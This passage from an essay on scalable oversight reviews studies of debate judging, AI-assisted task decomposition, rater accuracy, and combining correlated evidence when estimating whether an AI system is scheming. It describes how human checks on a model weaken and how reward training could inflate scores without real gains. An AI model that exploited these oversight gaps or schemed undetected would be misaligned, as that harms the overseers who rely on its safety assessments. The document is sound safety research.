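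Judges also tended to err toward believing claims. With a more neutral cut-off, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could reply only with quotations, and so could not point out what the argument left out.

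EleutherAI's *Factored cognition* found a similar pattern when the language model GPT-3 did arithmetic in steps. Mistakes increased with depth, and every step had to be right for the final answer to be valid.

### Newer tests with AI assistance

In more recent experiments, a model splits the task into subtasks, answers the ones it is confident about, leaves the rest to a person, and combines the results. Christiano and colleagues expected X to take over the splitting once it became capable enough.

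*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that this method got every deception-detection item wrong. The model created subtasks about what a conversation discussed but none about whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously, so the first step left out the question being asked. For some logic puzzles, the model translated each person's statement into formal logic with full confidence but created no subtask for solving the puzzle. It solved the puzzle only when it combined the answers, without structured human input. The paper concludes that delegation helps when a task splits into independent parts and hurts when the task has to be considered as a whole or requires expertise that the participants lack.

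*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* tried an improved version in which the model also explained how each subtask served the overall goal. Groups of three raters answered 3,957 questions on topics such as unsafe agent actions and deceptive behaviour, with and without this help. The help raised their accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%. Accuracy rose by 11.5 points on questions that the model got right alone, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on those it got wrong. The share of all questions on which people were right and the model alone was wrong fell from 13.2% without help to about 8% with it.

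The raters became slightly more accurate but considerably less useful as a check on the model, perhaps partly because they had little left to do. In one dataset of questions about different cultures, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers. The paper treats its comparisons as observational, so they don't establish that the help caused the change. The assistant also lacked the web search that the comparison model used for factual questions. Still, the pattern matches what happened to the freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers.

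Training a model to decompose tasks better is difficult for a related reason. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) points out that a reward for solving subtasks doesn't show whether they were the right subtasks to create. In its method, the model writes criteria for success before each subtask begins, so that it cannot fit them to the result. The paper avoids training the criteria on the task reward because the same model also does the work, and such training could raise the scores without any real improvement.

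### Combining correlated evidence

Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing scalable oversight methods are poorly suited to judging whether a new AI system is safe. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the alignment research on their successors. People and agents then combine the findings into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal).

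They argue in part that some subtasks remain hard to judge after decomposition. If researchers deliberately build a small misaligned model and find a way to detect its misbehaviour, somebody still has to decide how much this result applies to a larger system that became misaligned in some other way. Experts may disagree, and a wrong answer could invalidate any assessment that relies on the experiment.

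The other part is how evidence is combined. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a system is not scheming, but that all rely on the same unproven assumption about how AI agents behave. Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50%, and each paper would certainly look reassuring if the system were safe and half the time if it were scheming. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case all ten papers would look reassuring regardless. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and further papers based on the same assumption could not reduce it below that. An assessment that treated the papers as independent would therefore understate the risk about ninetyfold, even if each paper were otherwise sound.

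An overseer could make the shared assumption a separate subquestion, asking how likely it is to be false and what the papers would show if it were. This gives the right figure in the example, but only because somebody knew about the assumption. Bowkis and colleagues warn that some dependencies will be unknown, and that groups of papers can depend on each other even when no two are correlated. Relying on a few key papers makes the evidence simpler to combine, but the result then depends on whoever chose those papers.

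They accept that decomposition helps whenever people judge the subtasks more reliably than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results that people could check more carefully. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the condensed version, and its success would measure how much information had survived. This could reduce the number of correlated pieces, although a mistake that runs through the original research would presumably survive the condensing.

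Some evidence suggests that automated research can make progress despite these problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI agents found training methods that significantly reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. But public benchmarks could measure all ten, whereas Bowkis and colleagues are mainly worried about tasks where human approval is the only test. In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes of judgment, but a mistaken judgment that an AI system is safe might come to light only after the system is released.

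### How often experts agree

One experiment gives some idea of how reliable such judgments are. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 AI-written proposals for safety research. Four people scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. If both picked the better proposal with the same probability and erred independently, each was right about 62% of the time. A majority vote would need more than 40 such people to be right 95% of the time.

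Agreement reached 68% for judgments that researchers made after discussion and with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues credit the combination. Discussion alone did not help in their data, since agreement after discussion was 49% across all confidence levels. They then kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of these choices, or 83% on the 50 pairs that allowed a direct comparison. The best AI model agreed with 60%.

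This selection makes sense for building a test, but an overseer can't use it to avoid difficult decisions, because a safety assessment may depend on the questions nobody is confident about.

A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. They had about six minutes per proposal before the discussion, so more time would probably have helped. Misreadings by one researcher caused 17% of the disagreements, and ignorance of earlier work caused 9%. But 23% came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and tractability. Judging those three criteria separately would not resolve the last kind of disagreement, because it arises when somebody has to combine the criteria.
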